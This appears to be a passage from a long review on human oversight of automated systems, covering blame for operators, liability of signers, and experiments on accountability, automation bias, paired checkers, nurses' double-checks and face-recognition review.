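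Elish also gives an example of an actual sign-off. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automated lane change by clicking the turn signal, while its chief executive, Elon Musk, warned that drivers could not give up responsibility.

Elish suggests that operators are most exposed to blame just after a sudden, highly publicised accident, and does not claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators could not have known this from the display, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer.

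The crumple zone argument is a limited guide to sign-off rules. It concerns public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators take unfair blame. The pilots of Flight 447 had less than five minutes to respond, while an engineer can usually take another week or refuse to seal the plans. Engineer A, for example, could have found that the AI's design lacked safety features. A signer is in a crumple zone only if a reasonable check, in the time they had, would probably not have found the error.

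### The case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect of them, and the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. A government agency can defend a tool by pointing to the official who reviews its output, then blame that official for the tool's mistakes. In one of Green's examples, police officers were blamed for a wrongful arrest in Detroit after they used a false face match.

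Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the tool. In the signer model, this shifts attention from the signer's incentives to p and d, which the agency can change but the signer mostly can't.

Later critics add reasons why oversight in name only persists. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that organisations can gain legally from claiming to have human review. The EU's data protection law gives people certain rights only over decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so adding a person can remove those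 rights. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, and recommends replacing claims of oversight with explicit tests of reviewing power. Most of the capacities it lists correspond closely to parts of the signer model. Lack of time raises c, lack of expertise or evidence lowers d, and lack of incentives means that q or L is too small. It also lists authority, which the model leaves out, because finding an error doesn't help if the signer isn't allowed to reject the draft. According to *LAAF* (2026), substantive review decays into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too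 much to do or the output is fluent enough. Fluency plausibly has this effect by making the signer underestimate p.

Review can also make good output worse. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an error, and a reviewer fixes 90% of those but spoils 2% of the correct drafts. About 2.1% of the reviewed documents are then wrong, roughly twice as many as without review. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred experiments that found a similar pattern, in which adding a human reduced overall performance where the AI was better than people and improved it where the AI was not.

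Green's argument is strongest for risk scores and similar predictions, where the official has no better source to check the algorithm against. It is much weaker for checking whether a court case exists, because anyone can look it up. It also leaves open who handles individual errors, such as an incorrect note, after adoption, since institutional review happens beforehand. An agency could meet Green's standard and keep the sign-off if it had tested whether its signers caught errors.

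### The value of a liable person

A rule that catches no extra errors can still help victims, because a named, licensed signer whom local courts can reach is easier to sue than a foreign software company whose contract disclaims liability. If clients discover ten of the 50 errors in a firm's signed documents and recover $5,000 for each, they get $50,000 whether or not the signer read anything. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

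Liability can also give signers a reason to choose better tools and help customers judge how carefully a firm checks its work, which they can't see directly. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, models a provider's promise to pay if its work fails as a signal of real oversight. A report can no longer give that signal because it costs almost nothing to produce with AI. Since clients can't prove every failure, the promised payment has to exceed the loss to compensate them fully on average. If they can prove only half of the failures, the provider has to promise twice the loss.

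Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also shows why this often won't work. The promise is worth no more than the provider's reachable assets or the amount a court will enforce, whichever is smaller. In the signer model, a fall in p from 5% to 0.5% would raise the loss needed to justify a $200 check from about $22,000 to $222,000, which is more than many individuals could pay. Insurance protects the victim, but it also takes most of L off the signer unless the insurer monitors how they work. Bauer notes that customers can learn nothing about the quality of the oversight from cover by an insurer that doesn't monitor.

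These are good arguments for making somebody liable, but not always for making the signer liable. The vendor can lower p for every user at once, and the hospital decides how many notes a doctor has to sign in an hour. Sharing liability with the vendor and hospital would compensate patients at least as well and put pressure on those who can change the most. The case for making the signer liable is strongest where the signer controls the work and can check it, as an engineer in responsible charge is supposed to.

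### Which predictions can be tested

Researchers can test the two-checker model by giving people the same seeded errors to find alone and in pairs, and recording each person's misses separately. They can then calculate m in both conditions and r for the pairs. The model predicts that pairs will beat a single checker by less than they would if their misses were independent. If people's miss rates don't rise when they work in pairs, they aren't shirking, and any shortfall must come from correlation alone.

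Under the signer model, accountability should improve checking when errors are easy to find and likely to be exposed later, and do little when a check would probably miss them. Court certificates should reduce citations of invented cases more than misdescriptions of real ones. They should work better on people representing themselves than on lawyers who already know the risk, and the effect should fade as signers get used to the form. If the software improves while signers' workload stays the same, they should spend less time on each draft and catch a smaller share of planted errors.

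An investigator can test whether a signer could have found a particular error by giving the same document to twenty other professionals, with the same time and information, and counting how many notice it. Whether the signer deserves blame for the error is partly a moral question. Signers' beliefs about their chances of getting caught are harder to test.

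## Experiments on holding one person accountable

If signers check only when they expect to answer for what they miss, telling people that they will have to justify their decisions should make them check more. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s. They give people an automated aid that is sometimes wrong, tell a random subset that they will have to account for their performance, and compare the groups' errors. The aid makes the same mistakes for everyone, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the instruction.

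### Students in a simulated cockpit

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes the task in much of this research. Participants use a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also watch four gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge enters its red zone or their aircraft passes a marked point. An automated aid announces these events and recommends a response. Participants face 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The aid fails to announce six of them and gives a wrong instruction for another six.

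Skitka gave the aid to half of 80 students. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with it missed 2.44 on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed about four of its six wrong instructions, although Skitka had told them that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

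These students estimated that the aid was about 81% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. They followed it even though they thought it was wrong three times as often as it was. That is a bad sign for certificates whose main purpose is to remind people that AI makes mistakes.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used the same kind of task to test whether accountability would help. They told students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, but varied what the students had to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for steering or speed of response did not have this effect. People seem to work harder on whatever they expect someone to ask about. A doctor who signs for the accuracy of a note, but whose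 manager only asks how many patients they saw, is in much the same position as the students who answered for speed.

### Professional pilots and felt accountability

The same research group tested a small number of professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association in two samples, though these may include some of the same pilots.

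Felt accountability was not randomly assigned, so its link to checking is weaker evidence than it looks. A careful pilot probably feels more accountable and also checks more, even if neither causes the other. The researchers also looked for this pattern only after the planned comparison had produced a null result. Besides the small sample, a plausible explanation for that result is that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a licensing authority, and would die in a real crash. An interview with a researcher adds very little, much as naming audit partners seems to have added little in the United States.

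Pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings that confirmed the automation's message, when no such readings had been there. Similarly, a doctor who signs an attestation that they compared a draft with their memory of the visit may sincerely believe it and be wrong. The threat of a penalty for lying does not prevent this kind of honest mistake.

### Poor aids and absent supervisors

Accountability seemed to help more in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017). Fifty-two students looked for targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. The result is promising, but with only about 13 students for each combination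 of aid and instruction, there could still have been a gap too small for a statistical test to detect. People using an aid that is wrong four times in ten are also constantly reminded not to trust it, unlike people using an AI scribe that makes a serious error in one note in 25.

In these experiments, the person participants would answer to was usually in the room. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability works when that person is absent. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and Wilkins told the other half that the study was not collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in both partners' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports that,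 in an experiment of the same size with an AI partner, accountable people shared more and took more time. Wilkins's comparison is flawed because people who hear that their data won't count may stop trying, so the result could reflect a careless control group more than a careful accountable one. Sharing resources is also a very different task from catching errors.

### Telling people that the law makes them responsible

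A German-language experiment on hiring comes closest to a sign-off rule. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to pick the best five. The researchers planted three errors in each set, so that the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

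Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check. Another group read about the limits that EU data protection law sets on purely automated decisions. They also read that they were "obligated to verify the dashboard's assessment", were responsible for the decision, and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

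| Extra instruction | Detail pages opened, first job | Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Legal responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People who read the legal text were more likely to say that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5 on average, against 2.6 in the control group). But they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants. The warning nearly doubled the number of detail pages people opened for the first job, but it didn't significantly improve their choices. It also made them rate their own decisions more highly, which may not be a benefit.

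A modest benefit would have been hard to detect in this experiment. The control group already chose, on average, more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, only fairly large effects would show up. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt accountable too.

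The warning made the recruiters check more, whereas the students in the cockpit already knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. This is probably because the recruiters had ten minutes and nothing else to do, while the students also had to manage a joystick. A warning on a form may therefore do more for a lawyer with a free afternoon than for an emergency physician between patients.

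### When correcting is more work than approving

People may also let errors through because fixing them is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants checked figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

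Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and Beck and colleagues found no difference after controlling for differences between participants. Whether this result is acceptable depends on which mistake is worse. For a clinical note, a missed error is usually worse than an unnecessary edit, so a screen on which signing takes one click and correcting takes a minute of typing is badly designed. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create extra work for the person who finds it.

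Half the participants could also earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no meaningful effect. A typical participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so it was worth about 7.5 pence on average, and the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to the threat of a $5,000 fine.

Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Accountability gives people a reason to check, but it can't teach them those rules. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

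No experiment appears to have tested the effect of holding people accountable for text that a language model drafted. The nearest evidence is Spatola's account of research on different forms of AI assistance. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation, and when the direct-answer systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The research did not vary accountability, but it suggests that the effect of an instruction given on the first day may fade as people get used to a tool that is usually right.

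### Answering for the result or for the method

*Outcome accountability* makes people answer for the result, however they reached it, while *process accountability* makes them justify how they worked, whatever the result. Sign-off rules use both. A Florida lawyer certifies that the citations are accurate, which is an outcome, and a teaching physician attests to being present with the patient, which is part of the process.

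Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability, which holds people responsible for how they decide rather than for the results. In laboratory studies, people who answered for results tended to become anxious and defensive, and to stick with failing choices. But those studies usually lasted a single session and used stable tasks where the researchers knew the right method. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise their forecasts as the news changed.

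All the forecasters had the same training. The outcome group received scores for accuracy alone. The process group received a monthly score for their method. Half of that score was based on behaviour that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. A hybrid group received both kinds of score.

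The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. When the forecasts within each group were averaged, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of 63% would score about 0.277, and someone who always gave it 59% would score about 0.330. The outcome group's advantage was modest, but it grew over the ten months. People held accountable for their process, who had to justify their reasoning, wrote explanations that were more useful to others, and forecasters who read them became more accurate.

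Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability, and the gap was larger, 0.282 against 0.411. This comparison is the weakest part of the study because the two groups were not well matched, and the unaccountable forecasters received no training or feedback on their performance. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters did about as well without it, but the lack of feedback could.

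Differences in feedback are also the main obstacle to applying the tournament's result to signers. The outcome group received a new score about three times a month, so they could learn which of their habits worked. A lawyer whose opponent looks up every citation gets similar feedback. But a doctor who signs a note with a missing symptom may never hear about it, so outcome accountability may teach the doctor little. Process accountability is therefore probably the better choice for clinical notes, even though it came last in the tournament, because a hospital can ask how a doctor checked a note whether or not the note was wrong.

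Its weakness is that people can perform the required steps without real effort. A score that counts links and clicks encourages people to add links and click on things. Chang and colleagues explained the general method behind this part of the score but not exactly which behaviours counted, which presumably made it harder to game. They also had other people judge the quality of the reasoning, which takes more effort than counting but is much harder to fake.

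### Does signing first make people honest?

None of these experiments involved signatures. The best-known claim about signatures came from *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which reported that people who signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a tax or insurance form lied less than people who signed at the bottom. The proposed explanation was that signing first brings honesty to mind before people are tempted to cheat, whereas those who sign at the end have already written down any false figures.

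Vendors that sell through the US General Services Administration pay a fee based on the sales they report, and they used to sign the form at the end. The Association for Psychological Science's *Signature Honesty* describes how the agency worked with a government team of behavioural scientists to try moving the signature to the start. The team reported about $1.6 million in extra fees in one quarter. This result supports signing first, although higher reported sales are only indirect evidence of honesty.

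The original finding did not replicate. The five people who wrote the 2012 paper also co-wrote *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), which reports no effect in five related experiments or in a direct replication of one of the original experiments. In 2021 the journal retracted the 2012 paper after revelations that some of its data appeared to be fabricated, according to Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted*.

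The failed replications show that moving the signature makes no difference, and in those laboratory tasks merely signing a statement did not reduce cheating. But several laboratory studies have found that people cheat less after making an explicit honesty pledge than after making no declaration, perhaps because a pledge spells out what the person is promising. So the wording of an attestation may matter more than its position. The signing-first research doesn't support certificates that people sign before the work exists, such as Judge Starr's.

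Cheating studies also cover only some of the failures a sign-off rule is meant to prevent. Their participants know the truth and have a financial reason to misstate it, much like a lawyer who ticks "I personally reviewed the filing" without having done so. The studies don't cover honest mistakes, such as a doctor reading a note and missing an error.

### How a promised interview differs from a legal duty

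The experiments suggest that accountability helps when people know in advance that they will have to justify the accuracy of their work, and when they have the information and time to find the errors. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, adds that it works best when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. Signers usually do know, for example, that a hospital with a full waiting room wants the note signed.

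Legal duties differ from laboratory instructions in ways that probably matter a great deal. A participant who expects an interview knows that it will happen within the hour, whether or not they made a mistake. A signer answers only if an error does harm and somebody traces it back to them, which may take years, but the consequences are far worse and can include losing a licence. People rarely think only about expected costs. A signer who did would treat a certain interview that they would pay $50 to avoid as equivalent to a one-in-500 chance of losing $25,000. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, which suggests that the remote threat of a lawsuit may do less to improve checking than a small but certain embarrassment.

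Most of these experiments lasted one session, but a doctor may sign 20 notes a day for 30 years. The effect of accountability may fade over that time, though Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long it lasts. Real signers can also respond in ways that participants can't, for example by refusing to use the tool. On the other hand, experiments may understate the effect of accountability, because even the control group knows that a researcher is watching.

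A hospital could copy the most useful feature of the laboratory version, the certainty that people will have to explain their checking. Suppose a doctor signs 100 notes a week. Each week a colleague picks one at random, compares it with the recording of the visit, and asks the doctor how they checked it, even if the note is correct. Each note has only a 1% chance of selection, but the doctor will have to explain one every week. To find out whether this lowers the miss rate, and for how long, the hospital could randomly assign half its doctors to these reviews and plant the same errors in everyone's drafts.

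## Experiments comparing two checkers with one

An organisation that can't get one person to check harder can add a second checker. In theory this may help less than expected, because both people may miss the same errors and each may try less hard. Researchers have measured the net effect by giving individuals and pairs the same planted errors. Pairs did no better than individuals in a simulated cockpit, but found almost twice as many targets in a search for hidden letters.

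### Crews and cockpit automation

Skitka ran a version of the joystick and gauges task with 48 students working alone and 48 crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

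On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Crews and solo students did not differ significantly on either measure. In their journal article *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) also concluded that crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. If each member of a two-person crew missed 31% of events independently, the crew would miss only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to show a gap of that size.

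The set-up limited how much a co-pilot could help. Co-pilots had to divide their attention between the gauges and the arithmetic, and one who noticed a needle in the red had to tell the pilot, who had ten seconds before the gauge reset. A second person with their own button and no other task might have helped more, but real second checkers usually have other work too.

Skitka also varied the instructions. Some students were told they could check the aid against the gauges, and others that they must. A third group was taught about the two kinds of error that automation causes and how to avoid them. The third group followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must, and only the training made a significant difference. Nothing reduced the number of missed events. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every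 instruction from the aid, which had no effect. Many sign-off rules amount to an order to verify, which did little here even with a second person present.

In a parallel NASA simulation, professional pilots in two-person crews also made automation errors. None of them flew alone, so comparing crews with solo pilots requires other experiments.

### Social loafing

The usual explanation when pairs do worse than expected is *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka cites an experiment on spotting brief flashes on a screen, in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The cockpit study did not measure effort, so it can't show whether its crews loafed or simply missed the same things.

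Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured effort by recording how often people cross-checked an automated process in a simulated chemical plant, either alone or sharing the task with a partner. Cymek reviews this research in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) and reports that partners each checked so much less that a pair together verified no more of the automation's decisions than one person did (the difference was not statistically significant).

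A related experiment with 46 people added a group who knew that the researchers would track each partner's monitoring and report it back to them. People in this group cross-checked more than partners who did not expect this. If loafing comes from expecting nobody to notice, a record of what each person did should reduce it. A log of only two names and two times probably has too little detail to have this effect.

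### Nurses and planted medication errors

Nurses in many hospitals check certain drugs in pairs, and two randomised trials have tested the practice in simulated care. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more of the planted errors than one did, but many errors still went undetected.

A larger trial, published in March 2026, tested independent double-checking, in which each nurse separately confirms details such as the drug and the dose. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, checking some sets of medicines alone and others together, in random order. The last column of the table, calculated from the single-nurse figures, shows how many errors two nurses would catch if their misses were independent and each checked as well as they did alone.

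| Nurses | One nurse caught | Two nurses caught | Two independent nurses would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% | 86% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |

Overall, adding the second nurse produced about half the gain expected if the two checks had been independent. If the nurses had been equally careful alone and in pairs, that shortfall would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their misses, which counts as "high" dependence in the reliability technique THERP. But the newer nurses also seem to have been less careful when checking first in a pair. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone. The researchers call this social loafing. Someone who knows that a colleague will check after them can easily treat their own check as preliminary.

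The difference between the two groups of nurses is less certain than the overall result. It comes from a secondary analysis, and the six-point drop among newer nurses could easily be chance. Experienced nurses also had more room to improve, because they caught fewer errors than newer nurses when working alone. The trial doesn't establish that a second check makes newer nurses worse at catching errors, but it gives hospitals reason to doubt that pairing two newer nurses is a safe default.

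Independent checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines. Suppose, for illustration, that one set in 50 contains an error. In 1,000 sets there would be 20 errors, and two nurses would catch about two more of them than one nurse. The extra checking would take 83 hours, or about 36 hours for each additional error caught. That time is worth spending on a drug that can kill a child, but probably not on a vitamin. The researchers concluded that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and that improving how single nurses check might achieve more.

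Errors were also far more common in the simulation than in real care, with 640 chances to catch one in 1,160 doses. Nurses who see errors this often have good reason to stay suspicious, so single and paired checkers probably both miss a larger share of errors on a real ward. Staff there may also fail to keep the two checks separate.

### Inspectors searching for a rare target

Cymek's 2024 experiments used a task with rarer errors, designed to resemble reading mammograms. Participants searched 320 noisy images for the letter E among Fs. Only one image in ten contained an E, and a coloured frame put participants under slight time pressure. About 20 people worked alone, and another 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. In the first experiment, the second person did not see what the first had marked.

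People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%, counting any target that either partner marked. Partners spent as long on each image as solo inspectors and searched as much of it, so there was no sign of loafing. Pairs raised more false alarms, but only three on average over the 320 images, against 1.6 for a single inspector.

The partners' misses were close to independent. The first inspectors found 50% of the targets and the second 46%, so fully independent pairs would have found about 73% between them. Partners probably missed different targets because they hurried past different parts of the image. Every target was visible, and several people found each one, so most misses came from hurrying. In the cockpit, by contrast, both crew members became less watchful at the same moment because the same aid was silent.

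Some errors in AI-drafted text, such as a wrong date or a transposed dose, are like the letters in that anyone who looks at the right line can easily see them. A second reader should catch many that the first one skipped, but should help much less with errors that look like correct text, such as a brief's misdescription of a real court decision.

Earlier studies in Cymek's review looked at what each partner knows about the other. In a simulated ultrasound inspection of a copper part, people who knew that a second inspector would follow found as many flaws as people working alone. Unlike the result for newer nurses, this shows that going first does not always lead to loafing. In another experiment, participants who checked a document after somebody else had reviewed it spent less time and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less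 reliable. Of these studies, this one is the closest to reviewing AI drafts, and it suggests that second readers will tend to check less carefully as the first reader, or the software, gets better.

None of these comparisons gave a person working alone as much time as the two people had together. Cymek's pairs spent 15 seconds on each image, while solo inspectors spent eight. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra time rather than the extra person, and an organisation might get part of it by giving one checker twice as long. But someone who looks twice may well make the same mistake twice, especially if they misjudged an error rather than overlooked it.

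### Choosing a face from a candidate list

In a face search, the software picks the candidates and people decide whether any of them is the right person. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested the human step with real Australian passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Commercial software searched more than a million images and returned the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the same applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the match or say there wasn't one.

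| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 48% |
| Passport staff who review such lists daily | 24 | 48% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69% |

Somebody who always answered "no match" would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. Years in the job made no difference to accuracy, and individual passport staff scored anywhere from 20% to 85%. Earlier, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reported similar results when officers compared ID photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else, and were no more accurate than students.

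Examiners did better in the 2015 test because they chose fewer wrong faces, an error that can get an innocent person arrested. They were as likely as everyone else to miss the right face in a list, an error that can let a fraudster through. The test included only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and it is unclear how much of it came from training and how much from natural ability.

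The lists were hard partly because the software found closer lookalikes than researchers had picked by hand for earlier tests. Lookalikes tend to fool both checkers, so a second person should help less with these faces than with letters in noisy images.

### Two people comparing faces together

Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, compared pairs with individuals at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair shared a screen, discussed the faces and gave a joint answer. Pairs were more accurate than individuals, who were right about 80% of the time on a standard test. Having an experimenter in the room did not help people working alone, so company alone doesn't explain the benefit.

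A second experiment tested 36 students alone, then in pairs, then alone again. Pairs scored 94%, which was not significantly better than the 91% that the stronger partner had scored alone. This could mean that the weaker partner deferred to the stronger. But with more difficult photographs in a third experiment, pairs scored 87%, significantly better than the 81% that the stronger partner scored alone. The comparison is also a little unfair to the pairs. The higher scorer on a short test has often been lucky as well as good, so the stronger partners' true ability was probably lower than their first scores.

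The weaker partners did better alone after working in a pair. Low scorers tend to improve on a second test because their first score was partly bad luck, but in a separate group who did all three rounds alone, neither the group as a whole nor its weaker members improved. A police force could plausibly use joint sessions as training, then have the same staff judge real cases separately.

Dowsett and Burton describe an earlier study that is closer to separate checking. Participants worked alone to judge faces, and the researchers then pooled their answers. Pools of 32 people were almost perfectly accurate, far better than any individual. Using 32 people per match would be impractical for police, but the result shows that people's mistakes about faces are at least partly independent.

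Unlike a rule requiring two confirmations, pooling judgements can also correct a person who wrongly rejects a true match. Better accuracy in joint or pooled judgements therefore doesn't show that requiring two confirmations would improve accuracy overall.

### The influence of the software's answer

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how seeing an earlier answer affects people's judgments. They gave 376 volunteers 12 pairs of difficult photographs to judge. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", and were told that either a computer or a human had made the decision. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the effect of the label could be separated from the effect of the faces.

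| What volunteers saw | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance people required before saying "same person", but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. The label's source made no difference, although 18% of volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces and only 8% distrusted a computer's. So a colleague's conclusion may sway a second checker as much as the software's.

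Police comparing a suspect with a candidate are always in something like the "same person" condition, because the software has presented the face as a likely match. If two people each independently accept 25% of false matches, both will confirm 6.3% of them. At the unlabelled rate of 19%, both would confirm 3.6%. On this calculation, the software's suggestion nearly doubles the false matches that survive two checks, even if the checkers never communicate. Both people would also confirm only about half of the true matches. The photographs were hard and the volunteers untrained, so trained examiners should do better, but they would probably be biased in the same direction.

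A similarity score can do more damage by steering two people towards the same face. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which participants compared a perpetrator with three candidates, all of them innocent. The software's scores were random, but participants judged the faces with high scores to be more similar to the perpetrator. In this part of the experiment, 74% of participants identified one of the innocent candidates as the perpetrator, compared with 57% in another part, where the researchers attached random background details to the candidates, such as similar past crimes.

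If two people each made this mistake 74% of the time and picked among the three faces at random, they would agree on the same innocent person in about 18% of cases. If both always picked the face with the highest score, they would agree in 55%. Hiding the scores from both checkers might therefore prevent more of these shared errors than adding a third checker who can see them. Telling people to ignore the software may not be enough. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which participants followed labels on the screen despite instructions to disregard them.

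### How accurate the software is now

The best face recognition systems are more accurate than most people on good images. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* puts human error rates at 10% to 20% in ideal conditions, even for professionals, and notes that the top systems still struggle with blurred or badly lit images. Police often have images like these.

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, tested one widely used open-source algorithm on computer-generated faces. The algorithm missed many more people who were in the database when images were very blurred, dark or low-resolution. At the setting the researchers chose, however, when the right person was not in the database, it wrongly named somebody else most often on clear images, so a sharp photograph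 can still produce a false match. The researchers also report that false matches were often more common for Black faces, particularly those of Black women. They cite research suggesting that newer algorithms may make human review harder by returning more convincing lookalikes.

Better software can thus leave human checkers with fewer but harder errors. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes the teamwork in the few studies of people and algorithms comparing faces together as "far from ideal". People do well when the algorithm is right and badly when it is wrong.

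Combining separate judgements works better. In 2018, a team led by Jonathon Phillips of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces independently. Howard and colleagues cite this as a way to gain from both, provided that a third party merges the results.

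That result raises a question about the AI Act's rule against software serving as one of the two checkers. In the 2018 test, the algorithm gave a fresh opinion on pairs that the researchers had chosen. In a police search, the algorithm has already chosen the candidate, so its high score is the reason the face is on the list and not a fresh opinion. A second algorithm might be more independent if it makes different mistakes. But the Act's drafters also had a reasonable case for requiring people, since a person can notice that the suspect has a tattoo or was abroad that day, and can answer for the decision in court.

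### Choosing the second person

A second person helps most when they are skilled, judge without being influenced by the first answer, and know or notice different things. Two examiners with the same training and the same pair of images meet only some of these conditions. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares forensic examiners with "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. The two groups are similarly accurate, but super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person", while examiners are slow and careful and lean neither way. Pairing an examiner with a super-recogniser would plausibly catch more errors than pairing two of either, though the super-recogniser's lean towards a match makes it more important that the examiner judges independently.

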